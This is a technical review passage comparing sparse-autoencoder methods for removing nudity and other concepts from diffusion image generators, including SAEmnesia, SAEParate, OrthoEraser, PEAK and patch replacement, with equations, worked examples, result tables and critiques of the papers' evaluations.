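SAEmnesia removed 94 percent of the nudity detections by suppressing one feature. SAeUron removed more, and SAEmnesia surpassed it only with a second feature suppressed. The multiplier changed at the same time, from −49 to −600, so the experiment can't show that nudity needs two features. The paper doesn't report results for one feature at −600 or two at −49, either of which would have separated the two effects.

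The paper suggests that one feature fell short both because the training data contained few examples of nudity and because those examples came from two prompts, one for each sex. However, the first feature seems to have worked about equally well on both sexes. Four percent of the female-breast detections remained and five percent of the male ones, although the male counts are small. If the feature had mainly represented one sex, most of the remaining detections should have come from the other.

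A more informative comparison is with SAeUron, which used similar data but suppressed 205 features, while SAEmnesia suppressed two. The number of features depends on how the SAE was trained and how its users choose what to suppress, so it can't be used to count the parts nudity has inside the image network. Successfully removing a concept by strongly reversing one feature also doesn't prove that the feature contains the concept.

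The side effects of the stronger edit are also unknown. The paper lists the same CLIP score (30.98) and the same FID (14.72) for one feature at −49 and two at −600. The scores could be identical if neither feature is active on everyday captions, since the edit would then leave those pictures unchanged. The row may also have been copied. Cassano and colleagues found severe artefacts at large negative multipliers when SAEmnesia removed horses.

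### SAEParate and the cartoon dog

Suppose someone wants to stop a model from generating cartoon dogs but still let it generate cartoon flowers and ink dogs. Suppressing a dog feature damages the ink dogs, and suppressing a cartoon feature damages the cartoon flowers. The SAE needs a pattern of features that appears only when the dog and the cartoon style are present together.

SAEParate trains for this with a contrastive loss, which makes the activations of examples with the same label more similar and those of examples with different labels less similar. It first reduces each activation map to a single vector. For each position $p$, it measures how strongly the image network's cross-attention links that position to the words for the concept, and scales these weights $\alpha_p$ so that they add up to 1. The pooled vector is the weighted average of the feature strengths $\mathbf{z}_p$:

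$$\mathbf{r} = \sum_{p}\alpha_p\,\mathbf{z}_p$$

The patches that show the dog therefore count for more than the background, whereas SAEmnesia's labels treat both the same. In a test on one eighth of the training prompts, replacing the weights with a plain average lowered UA for objects from 95.6 to 79.4 percent.

SAEParate then scales each pooled vector to length 1 and calls it $\mathbf{u}$. For example $i$, with $\mathcal{P}(i)$ the other examples in the batch that have the same label, the loss is

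$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}(i)|}\sum_{j\in \mathcal{P}(i)}\log\frac{\exp(\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\mathbf{u}_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\mathbf{u}_k/\tau)}$$

with $\tau = 0.07$. Each batch contains pairs of activations for the same concept from neighbouring timesteps, so every example has at least one partner.

Take a batch with one cartoon dog as the example, a second cartoon dog with a similarity of 0.9 to it, and a cartoon flower with a similarity of 0.8. The loss is

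$$\log\left(1+e^{(0.8-0.9)/0.07}\right) \approx 0.21$$

When concepts combine an object and a style, SAEParate gives four times the weight to examples that share exactly one of these with the target, as the flower does. This raises the loss to 0.67. If training reduces the flower's similarity to 0.2, the loss falls to almost zero.

### Why the encoder has a second layer

An ordinary SAE encoder activates a feature when one weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a threshold, which isn't always enough to recognise a combination. Suppose an activation contains two numbers, the strength of "dog" and the strength of "cartoon style". A cartoon-dog feature should be active on a cartoon dog at (1, 1), but not on a very distinct ink dog at (2.5, 0) or cartoon flower at (0, 2.5). To stay inactive on the ink dog and the flower, each weight can be at most 0.4 times the threshold. The sum for the cartoon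 dog is then at most 0.8 times the threshold, so the feature is inactive there too.

An encoder with a hidden layer can compute the smaller of the two strengths, which is 1 for the cartoon dog and 0 for the others. SAEParate adds one such layer, with the smooth nonlinear function GeLU, and leaves the decoder linear, so each feature still has a single direction.

The new encoder helps only in combination with the contrastive loss. On the reduced training set, UA for objects was 58.1 percent with an ordinary SAE, 47.6 with only the new encoder, 83.8 with only the new loss and 95.6 with both. But separating concepts also increased the SAE's unexplained variance from 17.2 to 21.7 percent, so suppression can reach less of the activation.

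### Results on combinations and unseen styles

The test on combinations removes 50 object-style pairs. The table gives the share of pictures from which the target pair disappeared, then the retention scores for pictures that share its style, its object or neither.

| Method | Pair removed | Same style kept | Same object kept | Unrelated kept | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 42.2 | 62.5 | 70.9 | 87.3 | 65.7 |
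| SAeUron | 63.0 | 17.0 | 75.8 | 71.9 | 56.9 |
| SAEmnesia, adapted | 81.0 | 59.6 | 11.2 | 54.6 | 51.6 |
| SAEParate | 94.1 | 93.5 | 91.7 | 98.8 | 94.5 |

SAeUron evidently removes most of the cartoon style along with the cartoon dog. SAEmnesia removes most other dogs, even though Kim, Jung and colleagues assigned a feature to each combination for this test. SAEParate does far better than either, but its training prepared it for exactly these removals. The 50 target pairs made up at least a fifth of every batch, and the loss put extra weight on the neighbours that the test measures.

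Styles missing from the SAE's training data were harder to remove. When trained on 25 of the 50 styles, SAEParate removed 97 percent of those and 72.6 percent of the other 25, compared with 51 percent for SAeUron. In a similar test, SAEmnesia reached 53.1 percent and SAeUron 50.7 percent, so binding concepts to features helped very little with new concepts.

Kim, Jung and colleagues also report that SAEParate preserved objects better across all 50 styles, with a CRA of 97.4 percent against 80.7 for SAeUron. The SAeUron figure is probably wrong, since its CRA was above 98 percent on each half of the styles and the overall CRA should lie between those two values.

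After five objects were removed in sequence, SAEParate's retention was 87.7 percent, while SAeUron's fell to 5 percent. But SAEParate removed some of the objects less completely, with a UA of 66.7 percent for butterflies and 73.3 percent for cats. SAeUron's 5 percent is hard to reconcile with the 48.4 percent retention that *SAEmnesia* reports for it after nine objects. The two papers removed different objects and may also have used different multipliers.

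Neither system has shown clean separation on newer models, because better removal came with more collateral suppression. On SDXL Turbo, SAEmnesia raised UA from 13.9 percent with an ordinary SAE to 63.6 percent, but IRA fell from 85.6 to 45.2 percent. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium Turbo, SAEParate raised UA from 43.3 to 71.7 percent, but retention fell from 70.8 to 60.3 percent. The classifiers were trained on images from a different model, so these scores are only a rough guide.

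### Separating naked women from naked men

For the safety test, Kim, Jung and colleagues treated "naked woman" and "naked man" as two concepts and removed one at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.4. NudeNet counted exposed breasts and genitalia in pictures from sexual I2P prompts:

| Removed concept | Method | Female detections | Male detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unmodified model | 340 | 14 |
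| Naked woman | SAeUron | 253 | 19 |
| Naked woman | SAEParate | 89 | 14 |
| Naked man | SAeUron | 242 | 15 |
| Naked man | SAEParate | 266 | 0 |

SAEParate clearly separates the two concepts better than SAeUron does. The male results are based on only 14 detections, and removing "naked woman" left more than a quarter of the female detections, so this would be a weak safety filter.

The test also measures retention by whether nudity of the other sex survives, although a safety filter should remove that as well. CLIP scores on everyday captions fell slightly, from 31.06 to 30.70, but no test covered clothed people, swimwear or sculpture. The result shows that an SAE can distinguish two kinds of unsafe picture, but not whether it can distinguish unsafe pictures from similar harmless ones.

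### What the labels cover

Both systems learn to separate only labelled concepts. SAEmnesia acknowledges that similar objects still interfere with one another and that 20,000 or more concepts might be too many for one feature each. For a new concept, it suggests either training another SAE or using the existing feature with the highest score. SAeUron already uses the second option, which doesn't ensure that the feature is specific to the concept.

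SAEParate can work with coarser labels. In one experiment, Kim, Jung and colleagues labelled golden retrievers as the group to forget and 13 other dog breeds as a single group to retain. SAEParate removed the retrievers completely and kept 77.2 percent of the other breeds. SAeUron removed 75 percent of the retrievers and kept 33.1 percent of the other breeds.

A similar contrast might work for nudity, with swimmers, dancers, statues and medical pictures in the group to retain. Someone would still have to think of those categories beforehand. A fair test would leave one of them out of training and check whether the model can still generate it after nudity is suppressed. Nobody has yet run this test on either system.

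The labels also make both methods depend more on explicit prompts. SAEmnesia takes its labels from the prompt, and SAEParate can calculate its attention weights only if the prompt contains words for the concept. A prompt that mentions only a painter can produce a picture of nudity without containing any words for it. To train on that picture, a researcher would have to label the picture itself, for instance with a detector, and find another way to mark the relevant patches.

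## OrthoEraser and PEAK: protecting harmless features during removal

OrthoEraser and PEAK, both from 2026, use an SAE trained without labels and protect harmless content in the edit itself, whereas SAEmnesia and SAEParate change how the SAE learns. OrthoEraser subtracts only the part of the unsafe direction that is orthogonal to certain harmless features. PEAK fine-tunes the image network so that the unsafe features become inactive while the other features stay close to their original strengths.

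### How OrthoEraser chooses a layer and its features

OrthoEraser's SAE has 3,072 features, four times the length of its input vectors, so each vector must contain 768 numbers. That matches Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder but not its U-Net. So OrthoEraser evidently edits the encoded prompt, as SNCE does, and leaves the U-Net unchanged.

To choose a layer, Shi and colleagues use pairs of prompts with and without unsafe content. They look for the layer where attention most clearly links unsafe words, such as "naked", to the nouns they describe. The score of layer $l$ is

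$$\mathrm{SS}(l) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left[\mathrm{SA}_k(l)-\mathrm{CD}_k(l)\right]$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs. $\mathrm{SA}_k$ is the average attention weight between the unsafe words and the nouns in pair $k$. $\mathrm{CD}_k$ measures how much the attention of the remaining words differs between the two prompts, so subtracting it penalises layers where the unsafe word disturbs the whole prompt. Two layers with an average weight of 0.30 and disturbances of 0.05 and 0.20 would score 0.25 and 0.10.

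Layer 10 scored highest, and editing it left 5 NudeNet detections on I2P. Layer 9 had almost the same score but left 17 detections, while layer 3, an earlier peak, left 24. The highest-scoring layer therefore left the fewest detections of the three, but the score doesn't explain why layers 9 and 10 differ more in detections than layers 3 and 9 do.

OrthoEraser then computes SNCE's score, which combines strength and frequency, for each SAE feature on the unsafe prompts and subtracts the feature's score on the harmless ones. The features with the largest differences form the sensitive set. Unlike SNCE, which discards every feature that is active on the harmless prompts, OrthoEraser can select a shared feature if it is much more active on the unsafe ones.

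Two tests support the selection. Suppressing an equal number of random features left 598 of the original 646 detections, and amplifying the selected features raised the count to 691.

### Detecting coupled features by trial removal

A coupled feature is a harmless SAE feature whose activation shifts when the unsafe features are removed. To find such features, OrthoEraser subtracts the contribution of the sensitive set $S$ from an activation $\mathbf{x}$ and runs the SAE's encoder again on the result:

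$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x}-\sum_{i\in S} z_i\,\mathbf{d}_i, \qquad \delta_j = \mathbb{E}\left[\,|z_j-z_j'|\,\right]$$

Here $z_j$ and $z_j'$ are the strengths of feature $j$ before and after the subtraction, and the average is taken over the unsafe prompts. The $k$ features with the largest shifts count as coupled, and the edit then protects them.

Take an activation with only two numbers. An unsafe feature has the direction $\mathbf{u}=(0.8, 0.6)$ and a strength of 2, and a harmless feature has the direction $\mathbf{v}=(1, 0)$ and a strength of 3. The activation is

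$$\mathbf{x} = 2\mathbf{u}+3\mathbf{v} = (4.6,\ 1.2)$$

The trial removal subtracts $(1.6, 1.2)$ and leaves $(3, 0)$. If the encoder measured each feature by projecting the activation onto its direction, the harmless feature would fall from 4.6 to 3. The shift of 1.6 would mark it as coupled, while a feature at right angles to $\mathbf{u}$ wouldn't shift.

A perfect encoder would recover the harmless feature's true strength of 3 both times and show no coupling. The size of the shift therefore depends on how well the SAE separates overlapping directions, as well as on the diffusion model. The TopK rule can also cause shifts. Removing the unsafe features frees places among the active features, so a feature that had ranked just below the top K may become active even if it doesn't overlap with the unsafe direction.

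The label "harmless" is also too broad, because it covers every feature outside the sensitive set. If the SAE has separate features for "naked" and "topless" but OrthoEraser selects only the first, the second could easily be among the most strongly coupled features, and the edit would then protect part of the content it should remove. A truly harmless feature that is inactive on the unsafe prompts, however, will usually show no shift and get no protection.

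### Projecting the removal direction

During generation, OrthoEraser adds up the contributions of the active sensitive features and removes the part that overlaps with the coupled ones:

$$\mathbf{d}_{\mathrm{raw}}=\sum_{i\in S}z_i\,\mathbf{d}_i, \qquad \mathbf{d}^{*}=(I-QQ^\top)\,\mathbf{d}_{\mathrm{raw}}, \qquad \tilde{\mathbf{x}}=\mathbf{x}-\lambda\,\mathbf{d}^{*}$$

The columns of $Q$ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions of the coupled features. Multiplying the raw direction by $QQ^\top$ gives the part inside that span, and multiplying it by $I-QQ^\top$ gives the rest. Shi and colleagues prove that $\mathbf{d}^{*}$ is the closest vector to $\mathbf{d}_{\mathrm{raw}}$ that is perpendicular to every protected direction. Subtracting any multiple of $\mathbf{d}^{*}$ from the activation therefore leaves the activation's projection onto those directions unchanged.

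In the example, $\mathbf{d}_{\mathrm{raw}}$ is $(1.6, 1.2)$. Protecting $\mathbf{v}$ removes its first number, which leaves $\mathbf{d}^{*}=(0, 1.2)$.

| Edit | Resulting activation | Projection onto the harmless direction | Projection onto the unsafe direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4.6, 1.2) | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Plain subtraction, λ = 1 | (3, 0) | 3 | 2.4 |
| Projected subtraction, λ = 1 | (4.6, 0) | 4.6 | 3.68 |
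| Plain subtraction, λ = 3 | (−0.2, −2.4) | −0.2 | −1.6 |
| Projected subtraction, λ = 3 | (4.6, −2.4) | 4.6 | 2.24 |

At $\lambda=1$, plain subtraction lowers the harmless projection from 4.6 to 3 and the unsafe one from 4.4 to 2.4. Projected subtraction keeps the harmless projection at 4.6, but the unsafe one falls only to 3.68. For an unsafe feature of strength $z$ and one protected direction at an angle $\theta$ to it, the unsafe projection falls by

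$$\lambda z\,(1-\cos^2\theta)$$

The cosine here is 0.8, so the fall is $2\times 0.36=0.72$ instead of 2. With a cosine of 0.99, only 2 percent of the original effect would remain. Protection therefore weakens removal most where the harmless and unsafe features overlap most, which is also where the harmless features need protection.

A larger $\lambda$ can compensate. Shi and colleagues set it to 3. In their sample pictures, smaller values leave unsafe content and larger ones start to change the rest of the picture. In the example, $\lambda=3$ lowers the unsafe projection to 2.24, slightly further than plain subtraction does at $\lambda=1$, and the harmless projection still doesn't change.

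However, the harmless feature's strength can change even when the projection onto it doesn't. The last activation in the table equals $-4\mathbf{u}+7.8\mathbf{v}$, so the unsafe strength has changed from 2 to −4 and the harmless one from 3 to 7.8. These changes cancel when we project onto $\mathbf{v}$. Plain subtraction at $\lambda=1$ leaves exactly $3\mathbf{v}$, the harmless feature's true contribution. Which edit does less damage depends on how the later layers respond to these activations, which we can't determine from the geometry at one layer.

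Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the edited layer, because later layers transform its output nonlinearly. The edit also can't remove unsafe content in the SAE's reconstruction error. Protecting each additional independent direction leaves one fewer dimension for the edit. If the unsafe direction lies in the span of the protected ones, $\mathbf{d}^{*}$ is zero and the edit has no effect. Shi and colleagues expect this to become a problem when someone removes hundreds of concepts at once. This is an example of the trade-off that Wang and colleagues consider unavoidable.

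### What OrthoEraser's results show

OrthoEraser reduced the NudeNet count on I2P from 646 to 5, compared with 17 for SNCE. Its CLIP score on everyday captions was 31.33, compared with 31.34 for the unmodified model and 30.87 for SNCE.

The lead over SNCE comes from eight fewer detections of bellies and armpits and four fewer of male breasts. Both methods left three detections of female breasts and one of female genitalia. Detections of bellies and armpits fell from 300 to one, which isn't obviously a success for a method designed to spare harmless content.

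OrthoEraser's largest reported advantage is in FID, where it scores 1.15 and SNCE scores 16.64. OrthoEraser's score measures the shift from the original model's pictures, but the competitors' scores, which range from 16.64 to 22.87, could be measured against either those pictures or real photographs.

He and colleagues also compared SNCE's pictures with the original model's, so the reference images for these two methods were probably of the same kind. But the *OrthoEraser* paper doesn't say whether the competing methods used the same captions and starting noise. SPM, the adapter method, has the same FID as SNCE, so at least one entry may be a copying error. The same table also contains the Safe Latent Diffusion row with the mislabelled columns.

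Even if the FID scores are comparable, they don't show that the projection caused the improvement. SNCE subtracts a fixed amount from every prompt, whereas OrthoEraser subtracts in proportion to the sensitive features' current activation. If none of those features is active on a caption, OrthoEraser changes nothing, with or without the projection. Interpret-then-Deactivate also leaves most harmless prompts unchanged when it removes celebrities, and without any projection it reached an FID of 0.91 against the original model.

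Running OrthoEraser without the projection could separate the two effects. The paper has a row for direct suppression of the sensitive features, but its three values (17 detections, a CLIP score of 30.87 and an FID of 16.64) are identical to SNCE's, so the comparison appears to be between two different systems. That would also explain why the projected edit leaves 5 detections and direct suppression leaves 17, even though projection can only shorten the removal vector and so should weaken the removal at the same $\lambda$.

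Another variant suppressed only the coupled features. It left 604 detections and lowered the CLIP score to 29.95, so these features contribute to the picture but little to nudity. "Coupled-aligned suppression", which presumably subtracts only the part of the unsafe direction that the projection normally protects, left 12 detections with a CLIP score of 26.31. The low CLIP score suggests that detections fell simply because many of the pictures no longer matched their prompts, although subtracting the overlapping part may be enough to remove nudity by itself.

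OrthoEraser resists attacks slightly better than SNCE. P4D prompts succeeded in 34.6 percent of cases, compared with 42.6 percent for SNCE and 98.7 percent for the unmodified model. The success rate of Ring-A-Bell prompts fell from 83.1 percent for the unmodified model to 2.7 percent. The paper's text swaps the unmodified model's two success rates, but the figures here follow its table, which agrees with other papers about P4D. On violent I2P prompts, OrthoEraser reduced the share of flagged pictures from 40.1 to 15.6 percent, while RECE reduced it to 14.2 percent.

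Shi and colleagues also tested FLUX.1 Dev and two other image generators. NudeNet detections fell by 213 on FLUX.1, and CLIP scores fell by no more than 0.03 on any of the three. They did not measure the effect on swimmers, clothed people or statues separately, so the only evidence that the projection protects such content is averages and sample pictures.

### How PEAK selects its target features

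OrthoEraser has to run alongside the model. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar protection into the model itself, adapting it in two closed-form steps without training. PEAK also changes the weights, but it does so by fine-tuning and uses an SAE to measure which features the changes affect.

Jiang and colleagues train this SAE on the output of block up.1.1, the U-Net block that SAeUron uses for objects and nudity. Their training prompts include everyday captions, descriptions of objects and styles, and part of I2P. They describe the I2P part as a separate split but also report testing on all 4,703 I2P prompts, so the SAE was probably trained on some of the test prompts.

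For localisation, GPT-5.5 wrote 100 pairs of matched prompts, fifteen of which the paper prints. In five, the harmless version drops the word for nudity, and in the other ten it adds clothing, such as a suit or a gown. One of the "nude" prompts describes a woman in a white dress. None of these harmless versions describes a swimmer or an athlete, so a feature that responds to bare arms or a bare belly can look specific to nudity.

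PEAK scores each feature $f$ separately on the two groups of prompts. Let $Z_{t,f}$ be the feature's average activation at timestep $t$, and let $\mathcal{T}_t$ be the set of the most active features at that timestep. The score is

$$S_f = \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}Z_{t,f}\right)\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}[f\in\mathcal{T}_t]\right)$$

The first factor is the feature's average strength, and the second is the share of timesteps at which it is among the most active. A feature with an average strength of 0.4 scores 0.32 if it is prominent at 40 of 50 timesteps. A feature with an average strength of 0.6 scores only 0.12 if it is prominent at 10 of them. Features that stay active throughout generation therefore tend to score higher.

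PEAK targets a feature if its score is above a chosen percentile on the nudity prompts but not on the harmless ones. If the percentile were 99, about 13 of the 1,280 features would be above the threshold in each group, and PEAK would select those that appear only in the nudity group. The rule excludes the features that matter most in the harmless pictures, but it would still select a feature ranked fourteenth there if that feature were in the top 13 on the nudity prompts.

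In the main experiments, PEAK selects seven features. Jiang and colleagues link two to armpits, one to bellies and three to breasts, and they tested these six by setting them to zero:

| Features set to zero | Armpits detected | Bellies detected | Breasts detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115 | 132 | 283 |
| Two armpit features | 21 | 90 | 194 |
| One belly feature | 102 | 37 | 250 |
| Three breast features | 38 | 52 | 7 |
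| All six | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Each group of features mainly affects its own body part, which is good evidence that the SAE has learned features specific to each part. The separation isn't clean, though, since suppressing the breast features also removed about two thirds of the armpits. More importantly, half of these features represent body parts that are common in harmless pictures. PEAK treats these features as targets, so its protection of harmless features doesn't cover them.

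The result also contrasts with SAeUron's tests on objects, where setting even 30 features to zero removed almost nothing. PEAK's SAE has 1,280 features while SAeUron's has 20,480, so each of PEAK's features may represent more of the block's content. Broader features would make removal easier but increase the risk to related harmless content. But the two tests involve different concepts, so dictionary size may not explain the contrast.

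### Fine-tuning with two goals

PEAK starts with two copies of the image network, one frozen and one trainable. The frozen copy begins to generate a picture from an unsafe prompt and stops after one to eight denoising steps. Both copies then process the resulting latent, and the frozen SAE measures their features at up.1.1. The loss, averaged over image positions and examples, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f\in F} z_f^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{|\bar F|}\sum_{f\in\bar F}\left(z_f-z_f^{0}\right)^2$$

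where $F$ is the set of target features and $\bar F$ contains all the others. $z_f$ is a feature's strength in the trainable copy and $z_f^{0}$ is its strength in the frozen one. The first term pushes the target features towards zero, and the second keeps the others at their original values. Training changes only the cross-attention weights and takes 100 steps.

The two terms have very different weights. With seven targets, 1,273 other features and $\lambda=0.02$, a target feature with a strength of 5 adds $25/7\approx 3.6$ to the loss. A harmless feature that moves by 5 adds $0.02\times 25/1273\approx 0.0004$, about 9,000 times less. The second term is still essential, because without it the CLIP score fell from 26.63 to 16.64 and FID rose to 184.85. NudeNet found no nudity in this test, which shows that a model can get a perfect removal score even when its image generation is ruined.

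Both loss terms use only unsafe prompts. PEAK therefore learns to keep the background, pose and style of a nude picture, but its training doesn't include a test of how the new weights affect a picture of a swimmer. The loss also uses SAE features from only one block, so it neither suppresses nor protects anything those features don't represent.

### PEAK's results

The table compares PEAK with three of its nine competitors. The attack columns give success rates in percent.

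| Method | I2P detections | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | UnlearnDiffAtk | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 582 | 94.74 | 96.50 | 98.31 | 26.63 | – |
| RECE | 54 | 17.89 | 23.00 | 58.47 | 26.14 | 42.19 |
| AdvUnlearn | 21 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 16.95 | 23.96 | 49.11 |
| STEREO | 6 | 1.40 | 1.10 | 15.25 | 25.16 | 54.24 |
| PEAK | 6 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 16.10 | 26.46 | 41.59 |

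PEAK reduced detections from 582 to 6 and the average success rate of the three attacks from 96.52 to 5.63 percent. That average is 5.92 percent for STEREO and 5.98 percent for AdvUnlearn, so the three methods are practically equal on this measure. The UnlearnDiffAtk percentages are based on 118 prompts, and the attack succeeded on 18 of them with STEREO, 19 with PEAK and 20 with AdvUnlearn.

PEAK matches them while changing other pictures less. Its CLIP score is only 0.17 below the unmodified model's, and its FID is the lowest in the table. Jiang and colleagues also report a Kernel Inception Distance (KID) of 0.0000 for both PEAK and RECE. KID is a related measure whose average doesn't depend on the number of pictures. An estimate from 1,000 pictures would hardly ever be that close to zero by chance, but it can be negative, so the paper probably reports negative values as zero. KID therefore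 can't show which of the two preserves more.

These measures again describe everyday captions as a whole. The comparison includes ReCARE, whose paper found that STEREO often loses people, but not that paper's CARE score. It also leaves out every other SAE method, so it can't show whether fine-tuning protects harmless content better than SAeUron or OrthoEraser does.

PEAK also removed the cartoon character Snoopy from all test pictures of the character, while a classifier still recognised other objects in 94.8 percent of their pictures, about as often as before. It reduced recognition of Van Gogh's style from 95 to 13.7 percent without affecting other styles. PEAK could also remove Mario, although the SAE's training prompts didn't mention him. The only evidence for violence is sample pictures in which suppressing features for blood and injuries during generation made both less visible.

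### What the ablations add

Raising $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 0.05 steadily lowered FID from 44.10 to 38.13, while the number of detections stayed between 6 and 10. Jiang and colleagues chose 0.02, which left 6 detections, as the best balance between removal and preservation. At 0.05 there were 9 detections, and the difference of three could be chance, so a stronger preservation term might protect more while removing almost as much.

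PEAK's results also depend on which weights it trains. Training the whole U-Net gave a better FID (35.94) and CLIP score (26.56) than training only the cross-attention layers, but left 14 detections instead of 6.

The most revealing ablation replaced the selection of features:

| Seven features selected by | I2P detections | Ring-A-Bell successes of 285 | MMA-Diffusion successes of 1,000 | CLIP score | FID |
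|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 582 | 270 | 965 | 26.63 | – |
| Chance | 619 | 231 | 470 | 26.48 | 40.93 |
| Strength | 8 | 1 | 16 | 26.53 | 41.64 |
| Frequency | 9 | 5 | 4 | 26.18 | 47.98 |
| Both | 6 | 0 | 8 | 26.46 | 41.59 |

Strength alone works almost as well as the combined score, so the frequency factor adds little. Selecting features at random doesn't remove nudity, which confirms that localisation matters, but it does halve the number of successful MMA-Diffusion attacks. Some adversarial prompts apparently fail after almost any change to the model, so a lower success rate isn't always evidence that the concept has been removed.

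FID was also nearly the same for random features as for the selected ones. Either suppressing nudity features degrades images no more than suppressing random ones, or FID on 1,000 everyday captions is too coarse to detect the difference.

### Removal written into the weights

The choice between an inference-time module and changed weights depends on who runs the model. When a company offers image generation online, it runs the model on its own servers. Users only send prompts and receive images, so they can't switch off an SAE. The company can also adjust the suppression or correct a mistake without retraining the model.

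When a model is openly released, users run it themselves and can delete the SAE that OrthoEraser, SAeUron and SNCE rely on. PEAK uses its SAE only during fine-tuning, so the released model has no SAE to delete and takes no extra time to generate an image.

Users can easily avoid this protection for Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model in PEAK's main experiments, because the original weights are already public and anyone who wants unsafe pictures can download them. Changing the weights helps only if the developer does it before the first release.

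Even then, removal may not last. UnlearnDiffAtk still succeeded on 16 percent of its prompts against PEAK without changing any weights, and someone who has the weights can also train the model further. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) warn that a model may retain a concept even when it no longer appears in the model's pictures, and they cite evidence that light fine-tuning can bring the concept back.

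## Patch replacement: using sparse features to detect but not to edit

OrthoEraser and PEAK are designed to make the edit more careful, but Cassano and colleagues question whether SAE features are suitable for editing at all. They argue that the features detect a concept well but control it poorly, and propose using them only to find the patches that contain it. Their criticism also applies to SAEmnesia, which the paper's first two authors developed earlier.

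To reduce artefacts, *SAEmnesia* uses a multiplier of −1 for its sample pictures and suppresses features only in the last 25 denoising steps. Its benchmark scores come from suppressing features at every step, with multipliers that average −6.6. The sample pictures therefore probably look better than the ones used for the scores.

### Activations outside their normal range

SAeUron and SAEmnesia both multiply a feature's strength by a negative number. In ordinary use, the active features of an SAE have positive strengths, so a strongly negative one gives the decoder an input it never had in training. The size of the change matters too. Suppose a feature has a strength of 5 at some position and an average of 4 on pictures of the target, and the multiplier is −15. The new strength is

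$$-15 \times 4 \times 5 = -300$$

If the feature's direction has length 1, the activation vector moves 305 units. Cassano and colleagues found that unedited vectors have a length of about 100, so the edited one would be at least about 205 units long, whatever its original direction. The later layers of the image network have never processed a vector that long.

To measure the effect, Cassano and colleagues generated one picture for each UnlearnCanvas object and recorded the activations, with and without suppression, at the patches where the SAE detected the object. They tested SAeUron, SAEmnesia, an existing SAE for SDXL Turbo, and G-SAE, a method for training SAEs with labels that they adapted from language models. The first two columns give the share of individual values and of vector lengths that fell outside the original distribution at the median multiplier. The artefact rates come from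 a separate test on the benchmark's prompts.

| System | Values out of range | Lengths out of range | Artefacts with suppression | Artefacts with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 27.6% | 51.3% | 57.0% | 16.3% |
| SAEmnesia | 28.0% | 44.7% | 49.8% | 15.5% |
| G-SAE | 18.8% | 99.5% | 43.1% | 22.5% |
| SAE for SDXL Turbo | 83.7% | 100% | 61.0% | 8.0% |

The median appears to be taken over the range of multipliers each system searches, and is −15 for both SAeUron and SAEmnesia. SAeUron's chosen multipliers for objects average −21.25, so 27.6 percent probably understates its shift in normal use. SAEmnesia's average is −6.6, so 28 percent probably overstates its shift.

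These measurements don't prove that out-of-range activations cause the artefacts. Almost all of G-SAE's vectors have abnormal lengths, yet it has the lowest artefact rate under suppression. The share of out-of-range values is a better guide to the artefact rate than vector length, but four systems are too few to establish a pattern.

The SAE's reconstruction error is another possible cause. If Cassano and colleagues ran SAeUron without adding this error back, as Cywiński and Deja do, some of the damage would come from imperfect reconstruction. This can't be the whole explanation, because the edits for G-SAE and SDXL Turbo still produced artefacts in 43 and 61 percent of pictures. Those edits only shift the original activation along a feature's direction, so they don't lose the error.

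### How replacement works

Patch embedding replacement (PER) starts with the features that the existing system has already selected for the concept. At each timestep, it encodes the activation map and marks every position where at least one of these features is stronger than its average over the contrast set:

$$M_{h,w} = \mathbb{1}\left(\exists\, i\in F_c:\ z_{h,w,i} > \mu(i,t,D)\right)$$

Here $F_c$ is the set of selected features, $z_{h,w,i}$ is the strength of feature $i$ at position $(h,w)$, and $\mu(i,t,D)$ is its average at timestep $t$.

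PER then widens the mask by one patch in every direction, because information about an object spreads into neighbouring patches. A mask of 4 × 4 patches grows to 6 × 6 if the widening includes diagonal neighbours. On SAeUron's map of 16 × 16 positions, this increases the masked area from 6 to 14 percent of the picture.

Finally, PER fills each marked position with the activation vector from a randomly chosen unmarked position $(h',w')$ in the same map:

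$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_{h,w} = (1-M_{h,w})\,\mathbf{x}_{h,w} + M_{h,w}\,\mathbf{x}_{h',w'}$$

If the mask covers the whole map, PER uses Gaussian noise instead. The method doesn't use the SAE's decoder, so it adds no reconstruction error, and it has no multiplier to tune for each concept.

Every replacement vector is one the model has just produced. Cassano and colleagues confirmed that the replacements have nearly the same distribution as the map's other vectors. However, this check treats each vector separately, so it doesn't detect a normal vector in an unusual place, such as a piece of sky in the middle of a meadow. The later layers still have to process that arrangement.

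In a test with SAEmnesia's features, copying the nearest unmarked patch removed the object from only 59.51 percent of pictures, compared with 77.84 percent for random patches. The nearest patches should fit their surroundings better, but they probably still carry traces of the object. Gaussian noise did almost as well as random patches, with an average benchmark score of 89.86 percent against 90.95 percent. Removal therefore doesn't depend much on using normal activations, though these scores don't measure visual quality, where normal activations should help most.

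Replacement is also less selective than suppression within a patch. In the earlier example of a patch with bare skin and a beach, suppression would ideally remove the skin's contribution and leave the beach's, but PER discards the entire vector. PER also replaces a patch completely however far the activation exceeds the feature's threshold. If the threshold is 1.15, a patch with a strength of 2 is replaced as fully as one with a strength of 8.

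### Fewer artefacts

Cassano and colleagues used a vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-7B, to label each picture as good or bad. A picture was bad if it had a large blob that clashed with its surroundings, was mostly one flat colour, or showed a faint silhouette against a plain background. The artefact rate, which is the share of bad pictures, was 2 percent for the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5. PER lowered the rate from 57 to 16.3 percent for SAeUron and from 49.8 to 15.5 percent for SAEmnesia.

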